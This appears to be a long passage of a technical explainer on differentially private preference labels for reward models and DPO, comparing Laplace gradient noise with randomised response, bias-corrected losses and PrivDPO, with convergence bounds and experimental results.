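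*Federated Bandit* (Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) shows that such slow growth is possible in a federated system with a pure guarantee. Agents in the system, such as hospitals comparing treatments, repeatedly share private estimates with their neighbours. The part of the agents' losses that depends on ε grows with the number of rounds T as log^2.5 T, while the guarantee for each observation stays at ε.

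To cancel noise between steps, someone must know the noise from earlier steps, but in the running example consecutive batches come from different annotators. A device that adds its own noise can correlate it only with what that device sent before. At the extreme, it could add the same noise n in every pass. This is safe in a linear reward model with public texts, because two noisy gradients for the same comparison then differ only by a multiple of x that the server could have calculated itself. The device could instead send −yx + n once and let the server calculate the later gradients, for a total loss of ε however many passes follow. Storing one randomised label also keeps the total loss at ε, with far less noise.

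In a network that trains all its layers, adding the same noise on every pass would expose the label. The direction ∇z changes between passes, so when the server subtracts one pass's noisy gradient from another's, the noise cancels and leaves a difference that still depends on y. The server can calculate this difference for each possible label and see which result matches the one it observed.

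## What the noise costs in convergence

Laplace noise has a mean of zero, so adding it doesn't change the gradient on average. But it also moves the weights randomly at each step, and the developer has to take smaller steps, use larger batches or collect more labels to keep these movements small.

### A bound for noisy gradient descent

Let F be the average loss, w* the weights that minimise it, and g the noisy average gradient of a randomly drawn batch. One step with learning rate η changes the squared distance to w* as follows:

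‖w_new − w*‖² = ‖w − w*‖² − 2η g·(w − w*) + η²‖g‖²

The middle term is the progress, and zero-mean noise leaves its average unchanged. The last term is the cost, which noise always increases. The logistic loss of a linear reward model is convex, meaning that it never falls below any of its tangents, so the average of g·(w − w*) is at least F(w) − F(w*). Adding up T steps and rearranging gives

average excess loss ≤ R²/(2ηT) + ηG²/2

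Here the excess loss is F(w) − F(w*), R is the distance from the starting weights to w*, and G² is the mean squared length of g. The same bound holds for the excess loss at the average of all the weights visited. A learning rate of R/(G√T) minimizes the bound, making it RG/√T.

The noise enters through G². A trusted party adds noise with variance 2b² to each of the d coordinates of the summed gradient, then divides by the batch size B. With the Laplace scale b = √d/ε from the running example,

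G² ≤ 1 + 2d²/(ε²B²)

where the 1 is the largest possible squared length of the average gradient without noise. When the noise dominates, the bound on the excess loss is about √2·R·d/(εB√T). It doubles if the model has twice as many weights or if ε is half as large. Doubling the batch size halves it, while halving it through more steps takes four times as many.

In a single pass, the developer can't increase both B and T, because their product is the number of labels n. The noise part of the bound is then √2·R·d/(ε√(nB)), which shrinks as B grows, while the noise-free part, R√(B/n), increases. The bound is lowest at B = √2·d/ε, or about 1,450 comparisons in the running example at ε = 1. At that size, the noise on the batch average is as long as the longest possible gradient.

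If each device adds its own noise, the variance of the summed noise is B times as large, and G² ≤ 1 + 2d²/(ε²B). The noise part of the one-pass bound becomes √2·R·d/(ε√n). This term does not depend on the batch size, so in the local model only more labels, fewer weights or a larger ε can reduce it.

### One trusted party or 500 devices

In the running example at ε = 1, the noise on a batch has a length of about 1,450 with a trusted party and 32,400 with separate devices, while the summed gradient has a length of at most 250. If the best weights have a length of 3, which allows margins of up to 3 and predictions of up to 95%, the bound for one pass of 200 steps is 0.65 with a trusted party and 14 with separate devices. The loss starts at only 0.69, so the bound guarantees almost no improvement with a trusted party and none with separate devices.

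The bound covers the worst case. In an easy case, every x has length 1 and points one way or the other along a single axis, and the server only needs to learn which direction people prefer. At the starting weights, each gradient is +0.5 or −0.5, with a variance of about 0.25. Local Laplace noise adds a variance of 2,048, so averaging 100,000 noisy gradients is about as precise as averaging 12 without noise. If 65% of choices favour one direction, the server has a 15% chance of picking the wrong one. A trusted party adds the same variance once per batch instead of 500 times, which makes the average of 100,000 gradients about as precise as an average of 5,700 without noise.

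| Noise at ε = 1 | Who adds it | Length of noise on the batch average | Bound on excess loss | Equivalent noise-free labels, easy case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | 0.21 | 100,000 |
| Gaussian, δ = 10⁻⁶ | Trusted party | 0.27 | 0.22 | 88,000 |
| Laplace with LAP2, δ = 10⁻⁶ | Trusted party | 0.6 | 0.25 | 59,000 |
| Laplace, pure guarantee | Trusted party | 2.9 | 0.65 | 5,700 |
| Gaussian, δ = 10⁻⁶ | Each device | 6.0 | 1.3 | 1,400 |
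| Laplace with LAP2, δ = 10⁻⁶ | Each device | 13 | 2.8 | 290 |
| Laplace, pure guarantee | Each device | 65 | 14 | 12 |

Convergence depends more on who adds the noise than on the noise's distribution. Even pure Laplace noise added by a trusted party harms convergence less than Gaussian noise added by separate devices.

### The floor at a constant step size

With a constant learning rate, noisy training approaches the best weights and then fluctuates around them. For example, suppose a single weight w has loss w²/2, and noise with a standard deviation of 1 is added to each gradient. At a learning rate of 0.1, the initial error halves about every 7 steps, but w keeps fluctuating around zero with a standard deviation of 0.23. At a learning rate of 0.01, that standard deviation falls to 0.07, but each halving takes 69 steps.

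The same happens with many weights if the loss is strongly convex with minimum curvature m. By the recursion above, the average squared distance to w* then settles at a floor of at most ηG²/(2m). Shi, Xie and colleagues (2025) prove a floor of the same form in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Online Local Private Learning with SGD*, for training in which each person sends one noisy gradient. Halving the learning rate halves the floor but doubles the time needed to reach it. Doubling the batch size cuts the noise part of the floor to a quarter with a trusted party, or to a half with local noise, but halves the number of steps in a pass.

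A developer can remove the floor by shrinking the steps during training. If step i has size η/i^α, with α between 0 and 1, Shi and colleagues find that after n steps the squared distance of the final weights from the optimum falls as 1/n^α. For the average of all the weights visited, it falls as 1/n^(2α) up to α = ½ and as 1/n beyond that. When the loss is convex but not strongly convex, their best rate for the excess loss is 1/√n, reached with averaging and α = ½. In short runs, the poor early weights can make the average worse than the final weights. After training on 800,000 synthetic health insurance records, the averaged weights had a higher loss than the final ones whenever α was ½ or more.

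All this assumes that the gradient is right on average, but clipping can bias it. In a small logistic regression that Shi and colleagues ran 100 times, clipping made the estimated weights too large, probably because it mostly shrinks the gradients of surprising labels, which would otherwise keep the weights smaller. The bias disappeared when they instead down-weighted examples with long feature vectors, regardless of their labels. The running example avoids the bias in a similar way, since the developer limits the length of x before using the label.

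### Extra passes on a fixed budget

Without privacy, a second or third pass can make up for small steps. With a fixed total ε, each pass has to be noisier.

Let S be the length of the summed gradient over one pass and N the typical length of the summed noise when the pass gets the whole budget. If the gradients stay about the same, k passes give a signal of kS. Under basic composition each pass gets ε/k, so the noise in each step is k times as large. Over k times as many steps, independent noise grows by a further factor of √k. The ratio of signal to noise is therefore

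kS / (k·√k·N) = S / (√k·N)

Three passes lower the ratio to 58% of its one-pass value, and ten passes lower it to 32%. Under advanced composition, or a privacy accountant that uses the shape of the noise, the noise per step needs to grow only by a factor of about √k for k passes. The summed noise is then kN, and the ratio stays at S/N for any number of passes. In practice the signal grows more slowly than in proportion to k, because gradients shrink as the model improves while the noise does not.

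In the running example, with a trusted party and pure Laplace noise, three passes raise the bound on the excess loss from 0.65 to 1.07. If the noise grew only by √3, the bound would be 0.63, about the same as for one pass. Extra passes can still help when noise is not the main problem. With Gaussian noise from a trusted party, three passes lower the bound from 0.22 to 0.14, because most of the one-pass bound comes from having too few steps.

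Systems without a central server have the same problem. Rizk, Vlaski and Sayed (2023), in *Enforcing Privacy in Distributed Learning with Performance Guarantees*, analyse agents that send their models to neighbours at every step, with Laplace noise on each message. Their limit on the privacy loss grows in proportion to the number of steps, so keeping the total ε fixed requires proportionally more noise. They don't clip gradients, and their guarantee holds only with high probability. They also show that independent noise on every message does more damage than noise designed to suit the network's connections. A server collecting gradients from separate annotators can't use that design in this form.

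### The effect of dimension in theory and simulation

The error bounds of Shi and colleagues depend on the number of weights, d, through Ω, the mean squared length of the noise. They assume only that the ℓ2 norm of each gradient is at most some constant, so they take the largest change in a gradient to be twice that constant. This gives a Laplace scale of 2√d/ε per coordinate, in units of the constant. They state that Ω grows as d³(ln d)², compared with d for Gaussian noise. But at that scale each coordinate has a variance of 2·(2√d/ε)², which adds up to 8d²/ε² over d coordinates. Laplace noise therefore increases the squared error by one factor of d relative to Gaussian noise, rather than by two.

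Their simulations fit the smaller figure. They estimated a linear regression using one noisy gradient from each of 300,000 people, and repeated every setting 200 times. They compared Gaussian noise satisfying (3, 0.0015)-differential privacy with Laplace noise at ε = 1, 2 and 3. Laplace noise at ε = 3 gave about the same error as Gaussian noise when d = 5, but clearly more when d = 10. At ε = 3, the formula 8d²/ε² gives a squared noise length of 22 for d = 5, compared with 20 for the Gaussian noise, and 89 for d = 10, compared with 40.

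However, a δ of 0.0015 is hundreds of times larger than one over the number of people. At δ = 10⁻⁶, the same Gaussian noise has an ε of about 4.9. Laplace noise at ε = 4.9 would have a squared length of 8 for d = 5 and 33 for d = 10, both less than the Gaussian noise. The simulation shows how quickly the disadvantage of Laplace noise grows with the number of coordinates, but not that Laplace noise is worse at ten. A reward model has far more than ten weights.

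The same analysis shows how many extra labels local noise requires. In a long run, the error of the averaged weights depends on the sum of two covariances, one from the variation of gradients between people and one from the noise. Suppose the vectors x in the running example have length 1 and point in random directions, and the model's predictions are near 50%. The gradient then has a variance of 1/(4d) per coordinate before noise is added, and local Laplace noise adds 2d/ε². The noise variance is 8d²/ε² times the gradient variance, so with 1,024 weights and ε = 1 the server would need about 8 million times as many labels for the same precision. In the easy single-axis case, the factor was 8d/ε², or about 8,000. Real features lie between these extremes.

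One way to reduce the noise's effect on convergence is to reduce the number of coordinates before adding noise. Besides its Laplace mechanism, *Locally Private Distributed Reinforcement Learning* describes one that compresses each gradient with a random matrix and randomises the signs of the result. The server can recover the original gradient only approximately, so compression replaces part of the noise with recovery error.

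### What no private method can beat

A mechanism may perform badly because of its own design or because privacy itself limits accuracy. Minimax lower bounds separate these two causes, because they limit the accuracy of any method on the hardest problem in a given class. Chowdhury and colleagues prove such bounds for linear reward models when only the labels are private and people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model.

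In the local model, they measure the error by the average squared mistake in the margin over the comparisons, plus a small term for the weights themselves. For large enough n, the error on the hardest problem is at least a constant times

(d/n) · (1 + 1/(e^ε − 1)²)

The 1 in the brackets is the error from learning from a limited number of labels, and the second term is the error added by privacy, which is 0.34 at ε = 1, 2.4 at ε = 0.5 and 90 at ε = 0.1. These numbers don't translate directly into extra labels because the theorem doesn't specify the constant. The ratio of the two errors doesn't depend on the number of weights in the bound, but with Laplace noise on every coordinate it grows with d or even d², so the mechanism causes most of the accuracy loss in the local model. Estimators that randomise labels instead of gradients come within a constant factor of the lower bound if the features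 and weights are bounded.

In the central model, Chowdhury and colleagues bound the squared distance between the estimated and true weights from below by a constant times

d²/(nL²) + d/(n²(ε + δ)²)

where L is the largest length of an answer's feature vector. In the running example, L is 0.5, and at ε = 1 the privacy term is hundreds of millions of times smaller than the first. They note that an earlier bound for methods that hide the features as well has d² in place of d in the privacy term, so protecting only the labels leaves room for greater accuracy.

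Their central method is less accurate than this bound allows, by a factor of about d in the best case, and they leave closing the gap as an open question. The method still adds far less noise than a private training run. A trusted party that holds all the labels adds one random linear term to the total loss and then finds the weights that minimise it. For the running example at δ = 10⁻⁶, the random term changes the summed gradient by a vector of length about 175, whereas the pure Laplace noise from 200 batches adds up to a length of about 20,500. The proof requires the exact minimum, so a developer who stops at an approximate one has to add more noise. In their untuned simulations with 3 to 10 weights and up to 10,000 comparisons, the central method was more accurate than the local one, and training without privacy was the most accurate.

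Cho and Sun ask instead how much privacy costs the language model that uses the reward model. They protect whole records in the central model, and measure how far the resulting answers fall short of the best achievable trade-off between reward and staying close to the original model. Up to logarithmic factors, this shortfall is at most of order

d/n + d/(n²ε²)

The privacy term becomes the smaller of the two once n exceeds about 1/ε². With 100,000 comparisons, that would allow an ε as low as about 0.003. A proven lower bound for all private methods matches this rate once n exceeds about d/ε.

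The formula understates how much high dimensions slow convergence. Its hidden constants depend on the variance of the feature differences in the direction where they vary least. If these differences have a length of at most 1, this variance can't exceed 1/d, so the constants get worse as the number of weights, d, grows. Chowdhury and colleagues point out the same hidden dependence in their upper bounds.

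### Noisy gradients on preference data

Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with DPO on Anthropic-HH, a dataset of 161,000 comparisons about helpful and harmless answers. DP-SGD noise on all 3 billion weights cut the share of test pairs ranked correctly from 64% to 55%, even at ε = 16. The test loss fell only from 0.693 to 0.688, compared with 0.62 without privacy, and the average margin between the preferred and rejected answers reached 0.01 instead of 0.39.

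Training also took six times as long. DP-SGD clips each example's gradient separately, which prevents efficient batching. It also conflicts with the usual way of splitting a large model across several processors, so each processor had to hold the full model and needed over 80 GB of memory. Jiang and colleagues report similar results for two other models of about the same size.

These results may overstate the damage from noise, because the settings suited training without privacy. The batches had only 64 comparisons, and larger batches would have reduced the noise in the averaged gradient. The learning rate was unchanged, and the optimiser was AdamW, which divides each coordinate of the gradient by its typical recent size. If 64 clipped gradients all agreed and spread evenly over 3 billion coordinates, each coordinate of their sum would be about 0.001, while the noise had a standard deviation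 of 0.37. AdamW would then have scaled the steps almost entirely by the noise, shrinking the gradient's contribution at least 300-fold. A different learning rate and much larger batches might have worked better.

Cho and Sun avoid most of this by making only the reward model private. They froze Gemma-2B-IT, a language model with about 2 billion weights, and trained a linear scoring layer with 2,049 parameters on 32,000 comparisons from the same Anthropic collection. They used two passes of DP-SGD with Gaussian noise and δ = 10⁻⁵. They compared this method with private DPO and with a private version of the full RLHF pipeline, both of which trained 102,400 parameters added to the language model. The table gives the percentage of 8,000 held-out comparisons ranked correctly, averaged over three runs.

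| Method | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private reward model | 58.9% | 59.4% | 59.7% |
| Private RLHF pipeline | 53.0% | 52.9% | 52.8% |
| Private DPO | 51.9% | 51.9% | 52.0% |

Quadrupling ε improved the reward model by only 0.8 points, about as much as results varied between runs. Cho and Sun attribute this to the frozen features, which limit what a linear layer can learn with or without noise. If they are right, the noise already had little effect on the reward model's performance at ε = 0.5.

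The comparison with the other two methods is less convincing. The reward model ranked answers by its scores, but the trained language models ranked them by the total probability they gave each answer. DPO trains a model to raise the preferred answer's probability relative to the original model, but the test left out that comparison. Total probability also favours short answers. The language models may therefore have learned more than their 52% or 53% suggests.

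The synthetic experiments give a fairer comparison because the true rewards are known. With seven features, 1,000 comparisons and ε = 1, the private reward model's shortfall was 0.024 when the policy had to stay close to the original, compared with 0.270 for private DPO. With a looser restriction on the policy, both had a shortfall of about 0.043. With the loosest restriction and 100 comparisons, private DPO had the smaller shortfall, 0.176 against 0.323, because a policy that relies heavily on the reward model amplifies that model's errors.

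Cho and Sun also used the finished reward model to pick among the original language model's answers. In one example, a user asked for a businessman's phone number. The reward model selected a made-up number when it had two or four candidates, and a refusal when it had eight or more. It can select a good answer only if the candidates include one.

The number of trained weights probably explains much of the difference between the 55% in the DPO experiment and the 59% for the reward model. With the same noise per weight, a noise vector over 3 billion weights is about 1,200 times as long as one over 2,049. The linear layer also starts from features that separate good answers from bad ones fairly well, and its gradients have a known maximum length, so clipping distorts them less. Cho and Sun also reduce the noise by sampling batches at random. Their ε therefore limits what people can learn about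 the labels from the trained reward model, but not what a server can learn by collecting gradients from known annotators.

Both experiments protect whole records, which takes more noise than protecting labels, and both use Gaussian noise, as most such tests do. They therefore don't measure how Laplace noise on the gradients affects a reward model's convergence. The closest direct comparison of the two kinds of noise is in LAP2's classification tests, where a sentiment classifier trained with Laplace noise and ℓ1 clipping did no better than guessing. For a layer with 2,049 parameters and δ = 10⁻⁵, the single-step formulas give a pure Laplace noise vector about 13 times as long as the Gaussian one. A trusted party could bring the noise on the batch average down to the Gaussian level by using batches 13 times as large, or about 840 comparisons instead of 64, but each pass would then have 38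 steps instead of 500.

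## Randomising the label once instead of every gradient

Adding Laplace noise to a shared gradient randomises 1,024 numbers to hide one bit, the annotator's preference label. If the server already has the texts and the weights, the annotator's device can randomise just the label and leave everything else exact.

### Flipping a label

Stanley Warner proposed randomised response in 1965 as a way to get honest answers to awkward survey questions. For a preference label, the device keeps the annotator's choice with probability

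p = e^ε/(e^ε + 1) = σ(ε)

and flips it otherwise, before anyone else sees it. At ε = 1 it keeps 73% of labels and flips 27%. The server receives only the result, the recorded label, and computes the gradient itself.

The first answer is e times as likely to be recorded if the annotator chose it as if she chose the second (about 73% against 27%). This is the largest ratio that ε = 1 allows, so the guarantee is pure differential privacy. It covers the label but not the text.

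Randomised response uses the whole privacy allowance on every label. Starting from even odds, an observer can guess the true label correctly 73% of the time from the recorded label, but only 51% of the time from one gradient with Laplace noise at the same ε.

### How flipping distorts the reward model

If a share P of annotators would choose the first answer, the share of recorded labels for it is (2p − 1)P + (1 − p), or 0.46P + 0.27 at ε = 1. A reward model fitted to the recorded labels with the ordinary logistic loss learns the wrong margins:

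| True margin | True share choosing the first answer | Recorded share at ε = 1 | Margin fitted to recorded labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 1 | 73% | 61% | 0.43 |
| 3 | 95% | 71% | 0.89 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 73% | 0.98 |

At ε = 1, the recorded share can't exceed 73% however strongly people agree, so the fitted margin can't exceed 1. In general, the margin can't exceed ε. Each margin keeps its sign, so a developer who only ranks answers loses less than one who weighs the scores against a penalty for moving away from the original language model. Large margins shrink by a bigger factor than small ones, so multiplying all the scores by a constant doesn't restore them.

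Chowdhury and colleagues designed a loss that removes this bias. Let ỹ be the recorded label, and let ℓ(1) = −log σ(z) and ℓ(0) = −log(1 − σ(z)) be the ordinary losses for the two possible labels. Their loss is

corrected loss = p·ℓ(ỹ) − (1 − p)·ℓ(1 − ỹ)

It gives the recorded label slightly less than full weight and subtracts some of the loss for the opposite label. Suppose that the true label is y. With probability p the device keeps it and the corrected loss is p·ℓ(y) − (1 − p)·ℓ(1 − y). With probability 1 − p the device flips it and the corrected loss is p·ℓ(1 − y) − (1 − p)·ℓ(y). In the average, the terms in ℓ(1 − y) cancel, leaving

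(p² − (1 − p)²)·ℓ(y) = (2p − 1)·ℓ(y)

This is the loss on the true label times a constant, 0.46 at ε = 1. A constant factor doesn't move the minimum, so on average the corrected loss leads to the same weights as the true labels.

The ordinary loss on a recorded label equals the corrected loss plus (1 − p)(ℓ(0) + ℓ(1)). This extra term is smallest at a margin of zero, so training on flipped labels without the correction adds a penalty on large margins.

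Removing this penalty leaves the corrected loss with no lower limit, whereas the ordinary loss can't fall below zero. At ε = 1 the corrected loss keeps falling by about 0.27 for each unit the margin grows in favour of the recorded label. In the running example, contradictory labels normally stop the weights from growing indefinitely, but a network large enough to memorise every recorded label could keep lowering this loss forever. Chowdhury and colleagues limit the length of the weight vector. A developer who trains a whole network would need a similar limit or would have to stop training early.

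Another solution is to keep maximum likelihood but account for the flips by replacing σ(z) with (2p − 1)σ(z) + (1 − p), the probability of the recorded label. Chowdhury and colleagues could prove an error bound for this method only when ε exceeds a threshold, which would be 3 in the running example if the best weights have length at most 3. Weng, He and Zhou (2026), in *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment*, proved that the method achieves a near-optimal rate at every ε, so the corrected loss is not the only good option. The likelihood has a lower limit, and a label that strongly contradicts the model counts as a probable flip. But the resulting loss is not convex, so training may settle in a poor local minimum.

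### One flip, any number of uses

Once the device has sent the recorded label, everything that follows is post-processing. Weng and colleagues state this for all later training and model selection, as long as no step uses the true labels again. Three passes, a search over 120 reward models and 15 successive product versions all have the same total ε as a single pass.

The same holds for data cleaning. A developer can safely discard comparisons on which three annotators' recorded labels disagree, whereas filtering on the true labels would leak information about them. But randomising the labels makes the filter much less effective. At ε = 1, three annotators' recorded labels match only 41% of the time when the annotators truly agree, and 20% of the time when they are truly split two to one.

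The device must randomise each label only once and keep the result. If it randomised the true label afresh at every request, the majority of 11 replies would be right 95% of the time. Storing the result prevents this but makes the errors permanent. More training passes bring the weights closer to the best fit to the recorded labels, but they can't bring that fit closer to the true labels. If the feature differences in the running example have length 1 and random directions, the typical error in a margin is about 0.20 with 100,000 true labels and 0.44 with 100,000 recorded ones, however long training continues.

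Flipping the label afresh on each pass would let the noise average out, but under a fixed privacy budget each flip would need a smaller ε. With a total ε of 1 over three passes, the average would have about three times the variance of one stored flip. With an ε of 1 for each pass, or 3 in total, it would have about six times the variance of one flip stored at ε = 3.

### Randomising the coefficient instead

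The gradients for the two possible labels differ only in their coefficient along ∇z. PrivDPO, which Jiang and colleagues published in August 2026, therefore randomises that coefficient and leaves the direction ∇z exact.

Let ψ be the probability that the model gives to the answer the annotator rejected. The true gradient has length ψ‖∇z‖. PrivDPO replaces ψ with

- ψ + 1/(e^ε − 1), with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1)
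- ψ − 1 − 1/(e^ε − 1), with probability 1/(e^ε + 1)

At ε = 1, it adds 0.58 with a probability of 73% and subtracts 1.58 with a probability of 27%. These changes average to zero, so the gradient is right on average. Their variance is

e^ε/(e^ε − 1)²

which is 0.92 at ε = 1, 3.9 at ε = 0.5 and 100 at ε = 0.1.

In Ann's comparison from the earlier example, the margin is 1 and she chose the first answer, so her gradient is −0.27∇z. PrivDPO turns it into −0.85∇z with probability 73% or 1.31∇z with probability 27%. If she had chosen the second answer, the same two gradients would have been possible, with the probabilities swapped. An observer who sees one of them therefore learns no more about her choice than from the randomised label.

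Jiang and colleagues multiply each comparison's loss by a random weight, the randomised coefficient divided by ψ, and treat this weight as a constant when differentiating, so they don't have to handle each comparison's gradient separately. The code needs only ψ, which DPO already computes, so training takes hardly any longer than usual.

### Results on Anthropic-HH

Jiang and colleagues compared PrivDPO with uncorrected flipping and with two general methods for randomising a number, Duchi's mechanism and the piecewise mechanism. The general methods are noisier because they allow for a coefficient anywhere between −1 and 1, although flipping the label can only move it between two values that are 1 apart. At ε = 1 and a model probability of 50%, Duchi's mechanism has almost five times the variance of PrivDPO. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct after one pass over the training data.

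| Method | Test pairs ranked correctly, ε = 0.5 | Average margin, ε = 0.5 | Test pairs ranked correctly, ε = 1 | Average margin, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected flipping | 58.6% | 0.04 | 60.3% | 0.11 |
| Duchi's mechanism | 56.9% | 0.08 | 59.5% | 0.14 |
| Piecewise mechanism | 56.1% | 0.04 | 59.2% | 0.12 |
| PrivDPO | 59.4% | 0.15 | 63.6% | 0.32 |

Without privacy, the model ranked 64.8% of pairs correctly, with an average margin of 0.39. Each result comes from a single run, and accuracy varied by about one point between runs in preliminary tests. PrivDPO's lead over uncorrected flipping is therefore meaningful at ε = 1 but not at ε = 0.5. The small margins from uncorrected flipping are roughly the size expected from its built-in penalty.

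PrivDPO's lead over uncorrected flipping was wider in larger models of the same family. At ε = 0.5, the 32-billion-weight model ranked 65.2% of pairs correctly with PrivDPO, compared with 55.5% with uncorrected flipping. At the same ε, GPT-4.1, used as a judge, chose the 3-billion-weight PrivDPO model's answers over those of its non-private counterpart 49% of the time.

Jiang and colleagues also attacked the labels directly, by guessing each annotator's choice from the trained model's scores. They measured how much more training improved these guesses on the training comparisons than on comparisons the model had never seen. On Anthropic-HH, the difference was 9.8 percentage points for ordinary DPO and 0.01 for PrivDPO at ε = 0.5. It was 0.17 points for uncorrected flipping, which therefore hid the labels about equally well against this attack.

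Protecting the preference step isn't enough if another step uses the true labels. Developers often begin by training the language model to imitate the preferred answers, which reveals the annotators' choices. Jiang and colleagues instead train it on both answers equally, which loses no privacy because it doesn't use the labels. With randomised response, a developer could also use the randomised labels to pick the answers to imitate.

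### The same coin

PrivDPO and the corrected loss turn out to be the same method. Differentiating the corrected loss gives

gradient = ((2p − 1)σ(z) + 1 − p − ỹ) ∇z

Dividing this by 2p − 1 gives

- (σ(z) − e^ε/(e^ε − 1)) ∇z if the recorded label is 1
- (σ(z) + 1/(e^ε − 1)) ∇z if it is 0

These are PrivDPO's two possible gradients, and they occur with the same probabilities. If both methods use the same coin toss to decide whether to keep the label, then

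gradient of the corrected loss = (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1) × PrivDPO's gradient

At ε = 1 the constant is 0.46. In Ann's comparison, the corrected loss gives −0.39∇z or 0.61∇z, while PrivDPO gives −0.85∇z or 1.31∇z. With plain gradient descent, using a learning rate 2.2 times as large for the corrected loss makes up the difference. Jiang and colleagues' experiments use AdamW, whose updates are largely unaffected by constant factors in the gradient, so the two methods should train almost identical models in one pass.

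The identity shows that simple post-processing of flipped labels can remove the bias in DPO, since the corrected loss needs only the recorded label, the margin and ε. Jiang and colleagues write that it can't, and their experiments compare PrivDPO with uncorrected flipping but not with the corrected loss.

The methods match in a single pass but differ over repeated passes. PrivDPO tosses a new coin each time it processes a comparison, so its guarantee weakens to kε after k passes. All of the PrivDPO experiments use one pass. A developer who tosses the coin once, stores the recorded label and trains with the corrected loss gets the same first pass, and the guarantee stays at ε through later passes.

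Storing the coin toss can also remove the need to trust the server with annotators' true labels. PrivDPO's training code reads the true label to compute ψ, so whoever runs it can see every annotator's choice. With the corrected loss, the annotator's device can toss the coin and send only the recorded label, which the server then uses for training.

### The noise in the running example

At ε = 1, the variance of each coefficient is 0.92 and each x has length at most 1. The noise in the summed gradient of a batch then has typical length at most √(500 × 0.92), or about 21. Laplace noise added on each device has length about 32,400. Both methods give a pure guarantee at ε = 1, and neither requires the annotators to trust the server.

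This 1,500-fold difference is partly due to weaker protection in practice. To make a recorded label as hard to interpret as one Laplace gradient, the device would need an ε of about 0.025, which means flipping 49.4% of the labels. The batch noise would then have a length of about 900, still 36 times shorter than the Laplace noise, because the device adds no noise in the other 1,023 directions. The remaining factor of about 42 comes from using the full allowance.

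Noise in the spared directions does no harm in the earlier easy case, where all the feature differences lie along a single axis. With equally uninformative labels, 100,000 comparisons would then be worth about 15 true labels with randomised response and 12 with Laplace noise. Real feature differences vary in many directions, so Laplace noise does much worse than randomised response. A developer who considers the promised ε = 1 strong enough also has no reason to add more noise than it requires.

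### How many labels the flips cost

With predictions near 50%, n recorded labels are worth about

n · ((e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1))²

true ones. The formula holds whether the feature differences lie along one axis or in random directions.

| ε | Labels flipped | True labels that 100,000 recorded labels are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 47.5% | 250 |
| 0.5 | 38% | 6,000 |
| 1 | 27% | 21,000 |
| 2 | 12% | 58,000 |
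| 3 | 5% | 82,000 |

The loss is greater on comparisons where people mostly agree. If 95% of annotators would choose the same answer, the true labels vary little, and 100 labels randomised at ε = 1 are worth only about five true ones.

The same factor appears when a developer goes on to train a language model with the reward model. Wu, Thareja and colleagues (2025), in *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy*, study the usual objective, which rewards high scores and penalises distance from the original model. Their method fits the reward model by maximum likelihood with the flips built in, then lowers the scores of answers that the data cover poorly. Measured on this objective, its shortfall from the best possible language model is at most of order

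1/((e^ε − 1)² n)

for ε up to 1, leaving out logarithmic factors and constants that depend on the data and the objective. They prove a lower bound that matches this dependence on n and ε for large n. Without the penalty, earlier work had obtained only 1/((e^ε − 1)√n). The rate improves because the penalty makes the objective curve around its best point, so a small error in the rewards causes a shortfall proportional to its square.

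For a system that collects new comparisons while it trains, they prove that the total shortfall over T rounds grows only with log T, multiplied by 1/(e^ε − 1)² for small ε. They acknowledge that the algorithm behind this result would often be too slow to use.

Wu and colleagues tested the method for fixed data on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, with 38,821 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data. They randomised the labels once, then used them to train the reward model's scoring layer and, after that, the whole network for five passes. The language model's win rate was 53.8% before preference training, and 53.0% at ε = 0.1, 55.4% at ε = 0.5 and 60.7% at ε = 2 after it. If they used all 2,313 test comparisons, each figure has a sampling error of about one point, so only the result at ε = 2 is a clear improvement. Non-private DPO reached 70.4%, but it is a different training method, so the gap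 doesn't measure the effect of privacy alone.

### Answers with more than two options

Randomised response also works when annotators choose from K options. The device keeps the true choice with probability e^ε/(e^ε + K − 1) and otherwise picks one of the others at random. At ε = 1, it keeps 73% of choices between two options, 48% between four and 23% between ten. Chowdhury and colleagues extend their correction to this case, and their error bound contains the factor (e^ε + K − 1)/(e^ε − 1). This factor is about three times as large with ten options as with two, so offsetting the increase takes about ten times as many labels.

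In *Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data*, Qi, Wang and Wang (2026) compared three mechanisms on the World Values Survey, which asks people around the world about politics, religion and social norms. They rewrote 94 questions 20 times each and trained language models to predict a group's median answer. Randomised response changes the median at random. The exponential mechanism replaces the median with an answer drawn at random, favouring answers that more respondents gave. DP-SGD leaves the answers unchanged and adds noise during training.

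With Qwen3.5-9B, the average error, as a fraction of each answer scale, was 0.092 without privacy. The lowest errors with privacy were 0.089 for randomised response at ε = 16, 0.129 for the exponential mechanism at ε = 32 and 0.145 for DP-SGD at ε = 513. These results provide little evidence about useful privacy levels. Randomised response at ε = 16 is effectively ordinary training. Even at ε = 9 with four options, it would be expected to change fewer than one of the 1,500 training labels, as Qi and colleagues point out.

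Their second, more informative experiment uses GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of survey questions with each country's distribution of answers, and scores how closely a model's answers match people's. Training without privacy raised the score from 0.686 to 0.843. At ε = 1, randomised response achieved 39% of this improvement and the exponential mechanism 27%. At ε = 5, they achieved 96% and 71%. Both did better than DP-SGD.

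Randomised response protects a group's median, while the exponential mechanism protects one respondent's answer within the group, so the same ε doesn't mean the same protection. The paper describes randomised response as acting on each training record separately. If the 20 versions of a question were randomised independently, an observer could combine them, and the bound for the median would be 20 times the reported ε. Randomising the median once and copying the result to all 20 versions would avoid this.

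### Private synthetic comparisons

Randomised response doesn't help if the prompts and answers are secret too. *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment*, published in May 2026, protects whole records by replacing them with artificial ones. Its method, DPPrefSyn, works as follows:

1. A public model converts each private answer, together with its prompt, into a list of numbers. The method subtracts the list for the rejected answer from the list for the preferred one.
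2. Private versions of two standard statistical methods reduce each difference to 20 numbers and sort the comparisons into five groups with similar tastes.
3. DP-SGD trains a linear reward model for each group.
4. A language model writes five answers to each of many public prompts. A reward model, drawn at random in proportion to the size of its group, picks the best and the worst. These two answers become a synthetic comparison.

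As with stored flipped labels, any number of models can be trained on the finished dataset with no further privacy loss. But someone has to hold the private records and run the first three steps, so the method doesn't protect annotators from that party.

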